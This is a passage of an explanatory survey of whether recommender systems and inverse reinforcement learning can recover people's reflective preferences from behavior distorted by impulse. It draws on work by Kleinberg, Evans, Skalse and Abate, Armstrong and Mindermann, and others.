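System 2 also determines whether the user opens the app, based on the average value of a visit. If that value is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero.

The platform sees the length of a session but not its utility. With v = 2 and W = 1, sessions of the same expected length can have very different values:

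| p | q | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

A user with p = 0 enjoys four items and leaves, while a user with p = 2/3 enjoys two items, views two more without enjoying them, and ends up no better off than if they had stayed away.

### Why the platform goes too far

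Suppose the platform keeps v at 2, W at 1 and q at 1/2, and tries increasingly moreish content. At p = 0, the average session lasts two items and utility is 2. At p = 1/2, it lasts three items, but utility falls to 1. At p = 2/3, it lasts four items and utility is zero. If the platform assumes that longer sessions mean happier users, each change looks like an improvement.

Users keep coming as long as a visit is worth anything to them, and slightly more moreish content makes their sessions longer. A platform that maximizes session length therefore has no reason to stop making its content more moreish until users gain nothing from a visit. If it goes any further, they quit. At p = 0.7, a visit would be worth −0.33, so session length drops abruptly from four to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and point out that people who announce they are deleting their accounts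 are often among the most engaged.

Engagement and utility can also rise together. If p stays at zero while v and q increase, users enjoy each item more and want more of them. Moreish content may also be better content. Suppose v = 2 + 2p, so that value grows with moreishness, and keep q at 1/2 and W at 1. As p rises from 0 to 1/2, session length and utility both rise from 2 to 3. After that, utility falls, reaching zero when sessions last about 7.4 items. Session length keeps rising throughout, so the platform can't use it to detect when utility starts to fall.

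Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing engagement is nearly best for users if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, suppose p is at most 0.05, v is always within 0.05 of 2, and the best session for the user lasts four items. Maximizing engagement then reduces the user's utility by at most about 0.5 out of about 4.

Long sessions can also be a bad sign even when impulse plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. If p = 0, W = 1, v = 1.2 and q = 3/4, the user watches four items for a utility of 0.8. With v = 2 and q = 1/2, they would watch two for a utility of 2. A learner that attributed every gap between engagement and utility to impulse would be wrong here.

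Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, found another such gap in a model whose users always choose what they value most. The platform suggests two items at a time. Everyone quite likes popular items, while a few people love niche items and the rest dislike them. If the niche audience is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by never showing niche items. Showing one item of each kind, then dropping the niche ones for users who seem uninterested, increased utility by 53% and reduced engagement by only 0.12% when the platform cared enough about the future. The 53% depends on how much the niche fans gain. If 1% of users love niche items, the model has them value each one at 99, compared with 1 for a popular item, so most of the extra utility goes to very few people.

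### What the scrolling model leaves out

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that items are drawn independently from a fixed mix. A real feed reacts to each click, so one impulsive choice can affect what the user sees next. The model also assumes that users don't change, but Allcott and colleagues found that using social media today makes people use it more later. These two assumptions probably make the model understate how far a platform can drift from what its users want, although a feed that reacts could also learn to stop showing something.

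The basic model also assumes that the platform measures only session length. A real platform could count visitors too. If users have different alternatives to the app, they won't all quit at once. Kleinberg and colleagues show that average session length can then keep growing among those who remain while the number of visitors falls, which would be a warning sign.

In an extended version of the model, users choose from several suggestions instead of scrolling through a single stream. More suggestions give system 2 better options, but they also make it more likely that at least one will trigger system 1. If each suggestion independently has a 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five will is 67%. The number of suggestions that maximizes engagement therefore tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though Kleinberg and colleagues found a case where it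 was lower.

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) models users whose System 2 can refuse a tempting item to influence later recommendations. If a tempting video holds someone for ten minutes and a better one for five, an algorithm that maximizes viewing time will favor the better video only if the user turns down the tempting one more than half the time. The user gives up some enjoyment with each refusal, so the strategy is worthwhile only for people who look far enough ahead. Shirali finds that the foresight required can be considerable, but that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce it.

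Kleinberg and colleagues define the user's true utility as system 2's, so their model can't be evidence that impulses are worthless. In the model, an unwanted item is a pure loss even if the user laughed at it. If each unwanted item gave the user pleasure worth 1, and the model included that pleasure, the session with p = 2/3 would have a utility of 2 instead of 0, but the platform's log would be the same.

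## Can a model of human weakness recover the preference behind an impulse?

A standard learner counts each relapse as further evidence that the smoker likes smoking. A learner that accounted for people giving in to temptation could draw a different conclusion. It would need a model of the person's planner, the process that turns what they want into what they do, including its biases. Evans and colleagues built such a model and used it to infer a person's likely preferences and biases from their actions.

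### Wanting the cafe and buying the donut

The model uses hyperbolic discounting, under which a reward loses value steeply over a short delay and more slowly after that. A reward that is d steps away counts for only this fraction of its full value:

$$\frac{1}{1+kd}$$

The constant k sets how much delay matters. If k is 1 and each step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person takes $100 now instead. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On the thirtieth day, they change their mind and take the $100. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay removes the same proportion of a reward's value. People who discount exponentially never reverse their plans this way.

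People's choices also depend on whether they foresee the reversal. Evans and colleagues call a person naive if they assume that their future self will value things as they do now, and sophisticated if they predict their own later choices correctly. In their example, Alice and Beth each walk through a grid of streets to find something to eat. Both would rather eat at a vegetarian cafe than at either of two identical donut stores, but the shortest route to the cafe passes one of the stores. Alice is naive, so she takes this route, and she goes into the store when she reaches it. Beth is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to avoid the store.

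Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a donut is worth 5, a meal at the cafe is worth 10 and k is 1:

| Destination | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest donut store | 5 | 0.83 |
| Donut store on the way to the cafe | 6 | 0.71 |
| Cafe by the short route | 8 | 1.11 |
| Cafe by the long route | 10 | 0.91 |

Alice picks the short route to the cafe because it has the highest value. But at the door of the donut store, a donut is worth its full 5, while the cafe is two steps away and worth only 3.33. Beth knows that the short route would end in a donut worth 0.71, so she takes the long route. If the long route were closed, she would go straight to the nearest donut store, and an observer might never guess that she preferred the cafe.

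### From the route to the preference

A learner has to infer Alice's values from her route alone. Given that Alice is naive, that k is 1 and that she makes no random errors, it can infer that the cafe is worth between 1.5 and 3 times as much to her as a donut. Below that range, she would have gone to the nearest donut store, and above it, she would have walked past the second one. If k were 2, the upper limit would rise to 5 times. If k were 0.1 or less, no values would produce her route. The learner therefore can't estimate Alice's preferences without also estimating her bias.

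Evans and colleagues' program estimates everything together. Each hypothesis, θ, combines the value of each restaurant, the person's beliefs about which ones are open, the kind of discounting they do, the constant k and how prone they are to random errors. The program works out how a person who fitted each hypothesis would act and then applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

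Evans and colleagues spread the initial probability, P(θ), evenly over a limited range for each quantity.

Several explanations usually fit the same behavior. The program attributes Alice's route either to naive planning or to a high rate of random error. Beth's long route goes past a noodle shop. If the shop is closed, she may have gone there for noodles and then settled for the cafe.

In the main test, the program receives three choices by one person, who eats at a donut store twice and takes Beth's detour to the cafe once. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 that only counted the meals would put donuts ahead by ln 2, or about 0.7 units. Evans and colleagues' program gives a probability of 0.59, plus or minus 0.05, that the person prefers the cafe. The detour explains this result, because someone who preferred donuts would have little reason to take it, while someone who preferred the cafe could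 easily end up with donuts on the other two occasions. A version of the program without temptation infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the detour as a random error.

A probability of 0.59 means odds of only about 1.4 to 1, and that probability rises if the designer assumes from the start that large random errors are unlikely. The result also depends on people taking precautions, as many do, including those who set time limits on their apps in the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. A smoker who throws away a half-full pack gives a learner similar evidence. But a naive smoker who never takes precautions may leave a record much like a contented smoker's.

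The program also defines a person's preference as the value of a meal before any discounting, and it treats the extra pull of a nearby donut as a bias. Philosophers would dispute that definition. Another designer could use the same equations and decide that Alice's judgment at the door is what counts. The program can estimate how much Alice's valuation changes as she gets closer, but it can't determine which valuation deserves priority.

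### Asking human judges

Evans and colleagues checked the program against human judges, assuming that people are good at inferring each other's preferences in simple, familiar situations. In the first experiment, 120 people rated possible explanations for Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding temptation highest for Beth. However, they had seen two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe, and they knew that the walker had accurate information about the restaurants.

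The second experiment removed this background. The judges, 31 for Alice's route and 40 for Beth's, wrote their own explanations. False beliefs and plain preferences, such as liking one donut store better than the other, ranked above temptation in both the judges' explanations and the program's results. Temptation ranked lower in the program because it can explain these routes only if the restaurants' values fall within a narrow range, as they do in the invented example.

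In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three meals, and 54% inferred that the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so the judges may have been evenly split. Their answer resembles the program's 0.59 mainly because both are close to 50%. Even strong agreement would show only that the program's inferences match people's, and people can misjudge each other. Evans and colleagues write that priorities for later work include finding a better standard than human judgment and using more realistic settings.

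### Learning the bias from data

A designer using this approach has to choose in advance which biases to consider, and a wrong choice can do harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still finishes late. The student underestimated the work, but a learner that could explain the lateness only by hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night.

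Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead. Behavior alone can't reveal it, because more than one combination of preferences and biases can always explain the same behavior, so they assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. One version of their method also gave the learner the person's preferences for some tasks. The other assumed that the person's planning was close to optimal.

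Both versions use a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and predicts how the person will move. In the version with known rewards, the researchers train the network on tasks where they know what the person wants. On a new task, they keep the network fixed and adjust their guess at the rewards until the network's predictions match the person's actions. In the version without known rewards, they first train the network to imitate simulated people who plan perfectly, then adjust the network and the guessed rewards together.

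They tested the methods on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around small grids. For each method, they planned the best behavior according to the inferred rewards and calculated how much of the maximum true reward it would earn. This table gives the results in percent, including those for naive and sophisticated people who also made random errors:

| Method | All 12 kinds | Naive with errors | Sophisticated with errors |
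|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal choice | 67.0 | 52.8 | 51.5 |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 77.3 | 74.5 |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 89.5 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| Learn the planner, no rewards known | 86.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 |

With known rewards, the method was almost perfect for the error-prone people who faced temptation. Without known rewards, learning the planner worked about as well for them as assuming Boltzmann rationality.

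Shah and colleagues were more pessimistic than these averages suggest, concluding that the neural network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. When the simulated person chose optimally, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the learned planner with known rewards. But the exact planner did very badly with some of the simulated people who made random errors, and it averaged only 71.9% over all 12 kinds of simulated people. Their conclusion therefore holds mainly for people who, unlike real people, make no random errors.

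The researchers also tried adjusting the network and the rewards together without first training the network on perfect planners. The resulting rewards earned just 2.6% of the maximum, so this version had learned almost nothing about what people wanted. Yet it predicted people's movements on new maps better than the version with the initial training. For naive people without random errors, it predicted 71% of actions correctly, compared with 62%.

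The method's assumptions are hard to satisfy for a smoker. Someone who smokes every day and wants to quit is not planning close to optimally. To know the rewards, the designers would have to be sure what people want in some tempting situations, which is what they were trying to learn. They could use a game with cash prizes, where the rewards are known, but a person who plays patiently for money might still give in to a cigarette. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks.

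### What a lapse can reveal

A bias that the learner understands can be useful evidence. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that biased people can reveal more about their preferences than perfectly rational people do. For example, a learner that knows how Alice discounts future rewards can infer from her route that she values the cafe between 1.5 and 3 times as much as a donut. If a perfectly patient person walked to the cafe, the learner could infer only that they valued it more than a donut.

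Chan, Critch and Dragan also simulated drivers merging into traffic. The learner considered four possible sets of preferences, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their preferences were, so watching them gave the learner almost no information. Among drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, while the others merged. Watching one of these shortsighted drivers gave the learner about as much information as ruling out two of the four possibilities.

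Random errors can help for a similar reason. If a person errs more often when two options are close in value, their error rate shows how strongly they prefer the better one, whereas error-free choices would show only which one they prefer. Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that in some cases perfectly rational behavior carries no information about a person's preferences, while Boltzmann-rational behavior, which includes errors of this kind, identifies them completely.

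These benefits depend on the learner having a good model of the bias. In simulations, a learner that treated systematically biased people as Boltzmann rational could do worse than one that ignored their behavior and kept its initial guesses. But the model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two kinds of shortsightedness, a limited planning horizon and steep discounting, also did less harm than ignoring shortsightedness. If real people resemble the simulated ones, even a rough model of temptation would be better than none.

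### Errors a learner can survive

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a learner's model of people are harmless when the data are unlimited. An error is harmless by their weaker standard if the same behavior is best under the inferred and true reward functions, and by their stricter standard if both functions rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

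A learner that assumes perfectly optimal choice can't tolerate any error, even by the weaker standard. Suppose it assumes that people choose each equally good option some of the time. If someone likes tea and coffee equally but always orders tea out of habit, the learner will wrongly infer that they prefer tea.

The Boltzmann model is more robust. A learner that uses it will recommend the right behavior as long as the person picks the best action more often than any other in every situation, however they divide their other choices. Suppose someone likes fruit best, then nuts, then cake, but out of ten snacks chooses fruit six times, cake three times and nuts once. The learner will correctly recommend fruit, although it will wrongly rank cake above nuts. By the stricter standard, the only harmless mistake in the model is a wrong value of β. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for maximum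 causal entropy, a common model in which people trade off reward against variety in their behavior. By the stricter standard, the only harmless mistake in that model is a wrong weight on variety.

The weaker guarantee covers impulsive choices only when they are a minority. It would apply to a smoker who wants to quit and gives in four times out of ten, but not to one who gives in nine times out of ten.

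### Knowing the bias exactly

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that a learner with a perfect model of temptation can fail to recover the smoker's preferences, even with unlimited data.

They use the example of someone who can buy a gym membership, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. Buying is worth −1, exercising −16 and the benefits 30, while going home at any point is worth 0. If the person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile at the start:

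$$-1 - \frac{16}{2} + \frac{30}{3} = 1$$

Once a person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 to them, so they would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and doesn't use it, while a sophisticated person doesn't buy it. Skalse and Abate add a third type, the resolute person, who sticks to the original plan and exercises.

Suppose the learner knows that the person is naive and knows exactly how they discount. It could still not choose between the original values and this second, invented set:

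| | Buy | Exercise | Benefits | Go home after buying | Whole plan, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | −1 | −16 | 30 | 0 | 13 |
| Second set | 14 | −46 | 30 | −30 | −2 |

The second set of values adds 15 to buying and subtracts 30 from whatever the person does next. The next step counts for half as much as the present one, so the two changes cancel out at the moment of purchase. After the purchase, both options are worse by 30, so the choice between them is the same. The person therefore behaves identically under both sets. But without discounting, the original values favor joining the gym and exercising, while the second set favors staying at home. A learner designed to help the person act on their undiscounted preferences couldn't determine from this behavior which to recommend.

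Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any setting where a person's choices affect what situation they face next. In these settings, for every reward function there is another that produces the same behavior but implies different best choices for someone who discounts exponentially. Their proof requires the observed person's discounting to differ from exponential discounting at the first step of delay. If the two differ only at later steps, the problem still arises in some settings.

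The example also shows why nearly every model of behavior is vulnerable to a wrong discount rate, a result from Skalse and Abate's earlier article. The bonus of 15 and the penalty of 30 cancel out only for someone who values a reward one step later at 50% of the same reward now. A learner that assumed 60% would weigh present and future rewards incorrectly, and could infer values under which the wrong behavior would be best.

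Designers can reduce the ambiguity by ruling out some reward functions in advance. The second set describes someone who enjoys signing up for a gym and is miserable about leaving it. Evans and colleagues' program could not produce a comparable explanation of Alice's walk, because it estimates only the restaurants' values. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects IRL with economists' models of choice over time, cites another way to identify rewards exactly, which requires a known way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation. If the designer knew that going home was worth 0 even after buying the membership, the second set would be impossible. But that would mean assuming that the person feels no regret when they skip the gym, which a designer trying to learn about regretted impulses can't safely do.

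### Near misses

Skalse and Abate's 2023 results require exactly the right behavior or ranking, so they don't distinguish a slightly wrong answer from a disastrous one. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, by Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, studies the size of the error. In one of its cases, a tiny flaw in the learner's model leads to a huge error. The case amounts to a person choosing a setting on a dial that runs from 0 to 1. The person wants low settings but, because of a strange bias, greatly overrates a sliver of settings at the top. The learner's model is wrong only about that sliver. If the learner sees only one choice, and it falls in the sliver, the learner infers that the person wants high settings.

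Hong, Bhatia and Dragan consider such cases contrived, because the bias has to affect exactly the actions that the learner observes. A log that mostly records moments of temptation comes closer to meeting this condition than a random sample of a person's life would. A learner might model someone's choices of food, friends and work well, but if it observes only their cigarette purchases, all its data will come from the part of life it models worst.

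Their more hopeful result is that the error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model, as long as people respond to changes in value in a regular way. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. For shortsighted people, the limit on the reward error is proportional to the gap between the assumed and true discount rates. But this limit becomes very loose when either rate describes someone patient, so the guarantee is weakest for long-term plans.

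Hong, Bhatia and Dragan also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a learner that assumed nearly perfect play. As they gradually made its model more like the real players, it got better at estimating where the players were trying to land. These were real people, but their errors came from lack of skill rather than temptation, and the researchers knew where the pad was.

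The hopeful result is compatible with the gym example because it assumes that a learner with the right model could identify a single reward function from the data. In the gym example the learner could not, so a better model of the person's bias would not remove the ambiguity.

### From small grids to real people

Recent work has made models of human limitations more realistic. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated a driver who tends to overlook ice on the road. A standard IRL method couldn't reproduce the driver's routes, even when it was allowed to attribute them to a liking for ice. Their own method estimated the attention habits of 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company, but it took the drivers' preferences as known. Banerjee and colleagues name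 tests on human behavior as an important next step.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested a method on human players in which how far ahead people look can vary with the situation. It predicted 64.7% of the actions of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 71.8% of the actions of 47 people driving on a simulated highway, while a standard method predicted 54.9% and 62.9%. A measure based on how far ahead people seemed to look was correlated with motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking. However, the inferred rewards, which represent what people wanted, were consistent with those from the standard method, so the gain in accuracy came from a better account of how people plan.

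Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that a person's bias is constant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning, whereas earlier methods, including Evans and colleagues', assume that the way a person acts stays fixed. This could matter for impulses, since the customers in the film rental study seemed to get better at overcoming procrastination with experience. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) adjusts β for each piece of human feedback, so that a learner can discount responses that a bias probably influenced without discounting those from people who avoided it. But a learner that reduces β still can't treat smoking a cigarette as evidence that the smoker wants to quit.

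No one appears to have tested whether a bias-aware IRL method can recover people's preferences from a platform's logs. The closest large-scale work may be a 2024 travel-route prediction system that Kim, Jeong and their coauthors cite. It looked only ten steps ahead and predicted routes at least as well as a version with unlimited foresight. This tested prediction, though, and Shah and colleagues' experiment shows that a method can predict people well while misunderstanding what they want. Testing whether a method recovers preferences would require independent knowledge of what the people in the logs valued. Chan, Critch and Dragan used simulated people partly because researchers who misunderstood their subjects' biases could also be wrong about their true preferences, leaving no reliable answer to check against.

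Economists have come closer with a different method. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song used records of real phone use to estimate the effect of self-control problems, but they also needed an experiment with time limits to compare what people did in the moment with what they chose in advance.

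## Could more behavioral data settle what a person really wants?

Suppose that a video app's log shows someone picking junk 60% of the time. At least three accounts of this invented person fit the figure equally well:

- Impulse decides 60% of the choices and always picks junk, while reflection never does.
- Impulse never decides, and the person's considered taste is for 60% junk.
- Impulse decides half of the choices and always picks junk, while reflection picks it a fifth of the time.

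Let w be the share of choices that impulse decides, and let i and r be the shares of junk among impulsive and reflective choices. The log gives only their combination:

$$w\,i + (1-w)\,r = 0.6$$

A longer log would make the 60% estimate more precise, reducing the margin of error from about 10 percentage points after 100 choices to about 1 point after 10,000. But a system meant to serve the person's reflective preferences needs r, which could still be anything from 0 to 1. It would be 1 if impulse decided 40% of the choices and never picked junk. That might be true of someone who clicks on documentaries out of habit but, on reflection, would rather watch only junk.

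### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the same problem arises for behavior of every kind. They start from a person's policy, π, which is a complete description of what the person would do in every situation. They split it into a reward function, R, whose scores range from −1 to 1, and a planner, p, that turns R into π:

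$$p(R) = \pi$$

They also make the learner's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows the person's whole policy, π, and how the world works. More observation can't help such a learner, because it can already predict everything the person will do. Yet every possible reward function still fits π, because there is a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. A smoker's behavior is therefore consistent with loving cigarettes, wanting to quit, or wanting to keep the corner shop in business.

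IRL researchers already knew about milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward is harmless because it changes no choices. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even with a known planner, behavior in a single environment can't rule out offsetting bonuses and penalties like those in the gym example, however rich the data. If people chose optimally, a learner could resolve this second ambiguity by observing them in enough different environments. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that even this may not help when the learner doesn't know how irrational the person is.

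They also show how costly the ambiguity can be. In this literature, "regret" is not a feeling but a shortfall. If a system behaves in some way σ, its regret is the difference between the highest expected reward it could have earned and the expected reward it does earn:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\sigma,R) = V^*_R - V^{\sigma}_R$$

However the system behaves, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues.

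A simple video feed shows where the half comes from. Suppose the person either values each junk video at 1 and each other video at −1, or the reverse. If a share x of the feed is junk, the regret per video is 2(1 − x) for a junk lover and 2x for a junk hater, so the worst feed for either person has a regret of 2. The two regrets always add up to 2, so at least one is 1 or more. An even mix makes both regrets 1, which is half the worst case, and no feed can guarantee less.

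The bound describes the worst case. A system that had good reason to think junk haters were rare could do much better on average. But it would need a probability for each possible planner, and the person's behavior doesn't supply one.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a thing. They then describe three "degenerate" pairs, which reproduce the behavior perfectly and explain nothing about it:

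| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants every cigarette and every failed attempt to quit |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do and always picks the worst option |

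Each of these degenerate pairs consists of a program for the person's behavior and a few extra lines. No other pair can be much shorter than that program, because applying the planner to the reward function produces the behavior. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

A designer could exclude these three by hand, but the reversal in the last row also works on sensible explanations. Suppose the sensible account is that a smoker wants to quit but gives in to cravings. In the reversed account, the smoker wants to keep smoking but has a planner that reverses every goal before acting on it. Using a nicotine patch is then a mistake, while a relapse accidentally gives the smoker what they want. The two accounts predict the same behavior and differ in length by little more than two minus signs, but a system trying to help the smoker would do opposite things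 depending on which it adopted.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. One could penalize slow programs, but the pair with the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function fails because each degenerate pair has one very simple part. Requiring the two parts to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann expect that someone could build hybrids that pass.

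### How much of the argument is proved?

The regret bound and the claim that any reward function fits any behavior are both theorems. The claims about simplicity are less secure because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. A contrived language could use the single character 0 as its code for the correct pair, which would make that pair the simplest. Switching languages changes program lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, in which basic operations such as reversing a reward function take little code. They call these results semi-formal because "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

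The choice of language matters even for the reversed account. A strict version of Occam's razor halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit of code, so ten extra bits would make the reversed account about 1,000 times less likely. But a language built around penalties to avoid instead of rewards to seek could give the reversed account the same advantage.

Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that a sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones, but this is only a conjecture. They argue that a sensible account needs a lot of detail about biases, such as why an irrelevant number affects people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. It also depends on judgments about rationality that vary between cultures and individuals. And people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

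These reasons show that a sensible account would be long, but so would a full description of someone's behavior. If the brain contains something like wants and a planner, the shortest program for the behavior might work by simulating them. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they would have to include it. A similar argument could be made about physics, where a "law" that listed every event in history would fit all the evidence, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless for finding real laws. The comparison is imperfect because correct predictions are often enough for a physicist, while a system that helps people has to act on the reward function itself.

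In a note introducing Armstrong's shorter version of the argument, Rohin Shah points out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. It doesn't clearly extend to the techniques machine learning researchers use to keep their models simple, although Shah thinks those would probably fail too. In the discussion below the post, a reader objects that a few obvious facts would eliminate the absurd explanations. That morning the reader had picked up a knife and made a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seems to rule out a planner that always picks the worst option. Armstrong replies that each such example excludes some explanations but leaves a vast number of others, so adding enough examples would amount to specifying the person's values by hand. The example also assumes that the reader didn't want to be stabbed, which is obvious to people but can't be inferred from the behavior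 alone.

### Why people agree about temptation

If a colleague vows to quit smoking, throws away a pack and buys another an hour later, most people will say that the colleague gave in to temptation, and hardly anyone will say that throwing away the pack was the mistake. Since behavior alone can't justify this judgment, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, which they call normative assumptions. These are beliefs about what counts as rational, or about what people are likely to want, that favor one explanation over another when both predict the same behavior.

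*Normative assumptions* describes three versions of a sale. In the first, buyers offer more after hearing a high but irrelevant number, and almost everyone calls this a bias. In the second, they offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them, which Armstrong places somewhere between bias and rationality. In the third, the exchange is also broadcast to the world, and Armstrong considers the buyers' behavior perfectly rational. The offers could change by the same amount in all three versions. Armstrong writes that rationality is "mainly a theory about what doesn't matter", and people judge the versions differently because they think a random number shouldn't matter to a buyer and a public insult should.

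People disagree about this in less familiar cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite one study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Most people would agree about the colleague's cigarette, but they might well disagree about whether Emily's sudden departure from her doctorate was a lapse.

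Another of Armstrong's posts, *Normative assumptions: regret*, examines the assumption that expressions of regret are accurate. A person receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. They may prefer the sword and be telling the truth, or they may prefer the iPhone and simply like saying these words on these occasions. If we assume that expressions of regret are accurate, the person must prefer the sword.

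The person could still, strangely, want the sword, want to lie about it, and botch the lie. But suppose they can influence which gift arrives, and they keep trying to get the sword. To maintain that they botched a lie, an observer would have to say that they plan well when seeking gifts and badly when speaking. Occam's razor now counts against this explanation because it is more complicated. Simplicity can therefore help once someone has supplied a normative assumption, even if it isn't enough by itself.

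The assumption about regret has exceptions too. A person who thanks a formal relative for an iPhone may only be polite. Armstrong also warns that a system guided by regret alone could become a mere regret minimizer. It might, for instance, steer people away from anything they could later regret.

### Predicting people and improving on them

In 2015, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a related argument without the theorems. He imagined having unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to use both to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano thought it was far from solved.

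A system that copied the person perfectly would also copy their mistakes. To do better than the person, it needs a model of mistakes to identify which behavior to discard, and Christiano calls this model "the main affair". The usual machine learning method of rewarding accurate predictions can't find such a model, because an accurate model has to predict a person's relapse as well as their vow to quit. Christiano also thought that progress in cognitive science might show that the question was badly defined.

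Christiano made an exception for narrow tasks in which people choose fairly rationally, such as driving from one place to another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes how the developers of Google Maps later inferred route preferences from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16% to 24%. Choosing a video is also a narrow task, but people agree less about whether a video was a mistake to choose than about whether a turn was.

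In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and colleagues start from psychology and are more hopeful. They define an inversion problem as one in which the goal depends on a mental state that the data don't record and that must be inferred from behavior. The smart pantry, which kept ordering more Doritos, failed because it treated this as a pure prediction problem. They compare behavioral data to sonar. A submarine commander can't interpret the time an echo takes to return without a theory of how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Similarly, interpreting a log of clicks requires a theory of how mental states lead to clicks.

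Such a theory can be useful even if incomplete. For example, people tend to click the search results at the top of a page whether or not they are the best ones. Researchers measured this habit by tracking people's eyes, and search engines improved their rankings by allowing for it. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest comparing actions that require different amounts of thought, such as clicking an article and commenting on it. If a topic gets many clicks but few comments, the clicks may be poor evidence of what people want. But even comments are partly automatic. To estimate fully deliberate choices, a designer would have to extrapolate beyond the data using a mathematical model that psychologists mostly haven't built.

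The comparison with sonar is also limited because a submarine's crew can eventually check whether the object was there, while Kleinberg and colleagues concede that nobody can hope to measure a person's true preferences. The pantry's designers could learn from a psychological theory how tempting Doritos are, but they would still have to decide that the temptation shouldn't count.

### Experiments instead of logs

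A system could also learn by changing what happens to people and observing how they respond. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study this in *From Observation to Intervention*, using a model where users repeatedly choose among options that succeed or fail at unknown rates. Some users perceive the results with a fixed bias. For example, suppose a channel's videos satisfy a user 30% of the time, but the user remembers half of the disappointing ones as satisfying. This user will behave exactly like an unbiased person who finds 65% of the videos satisfying. The researchers prove that no method using only the users' choices can reliably do better than guessing which kind of user it is observing.

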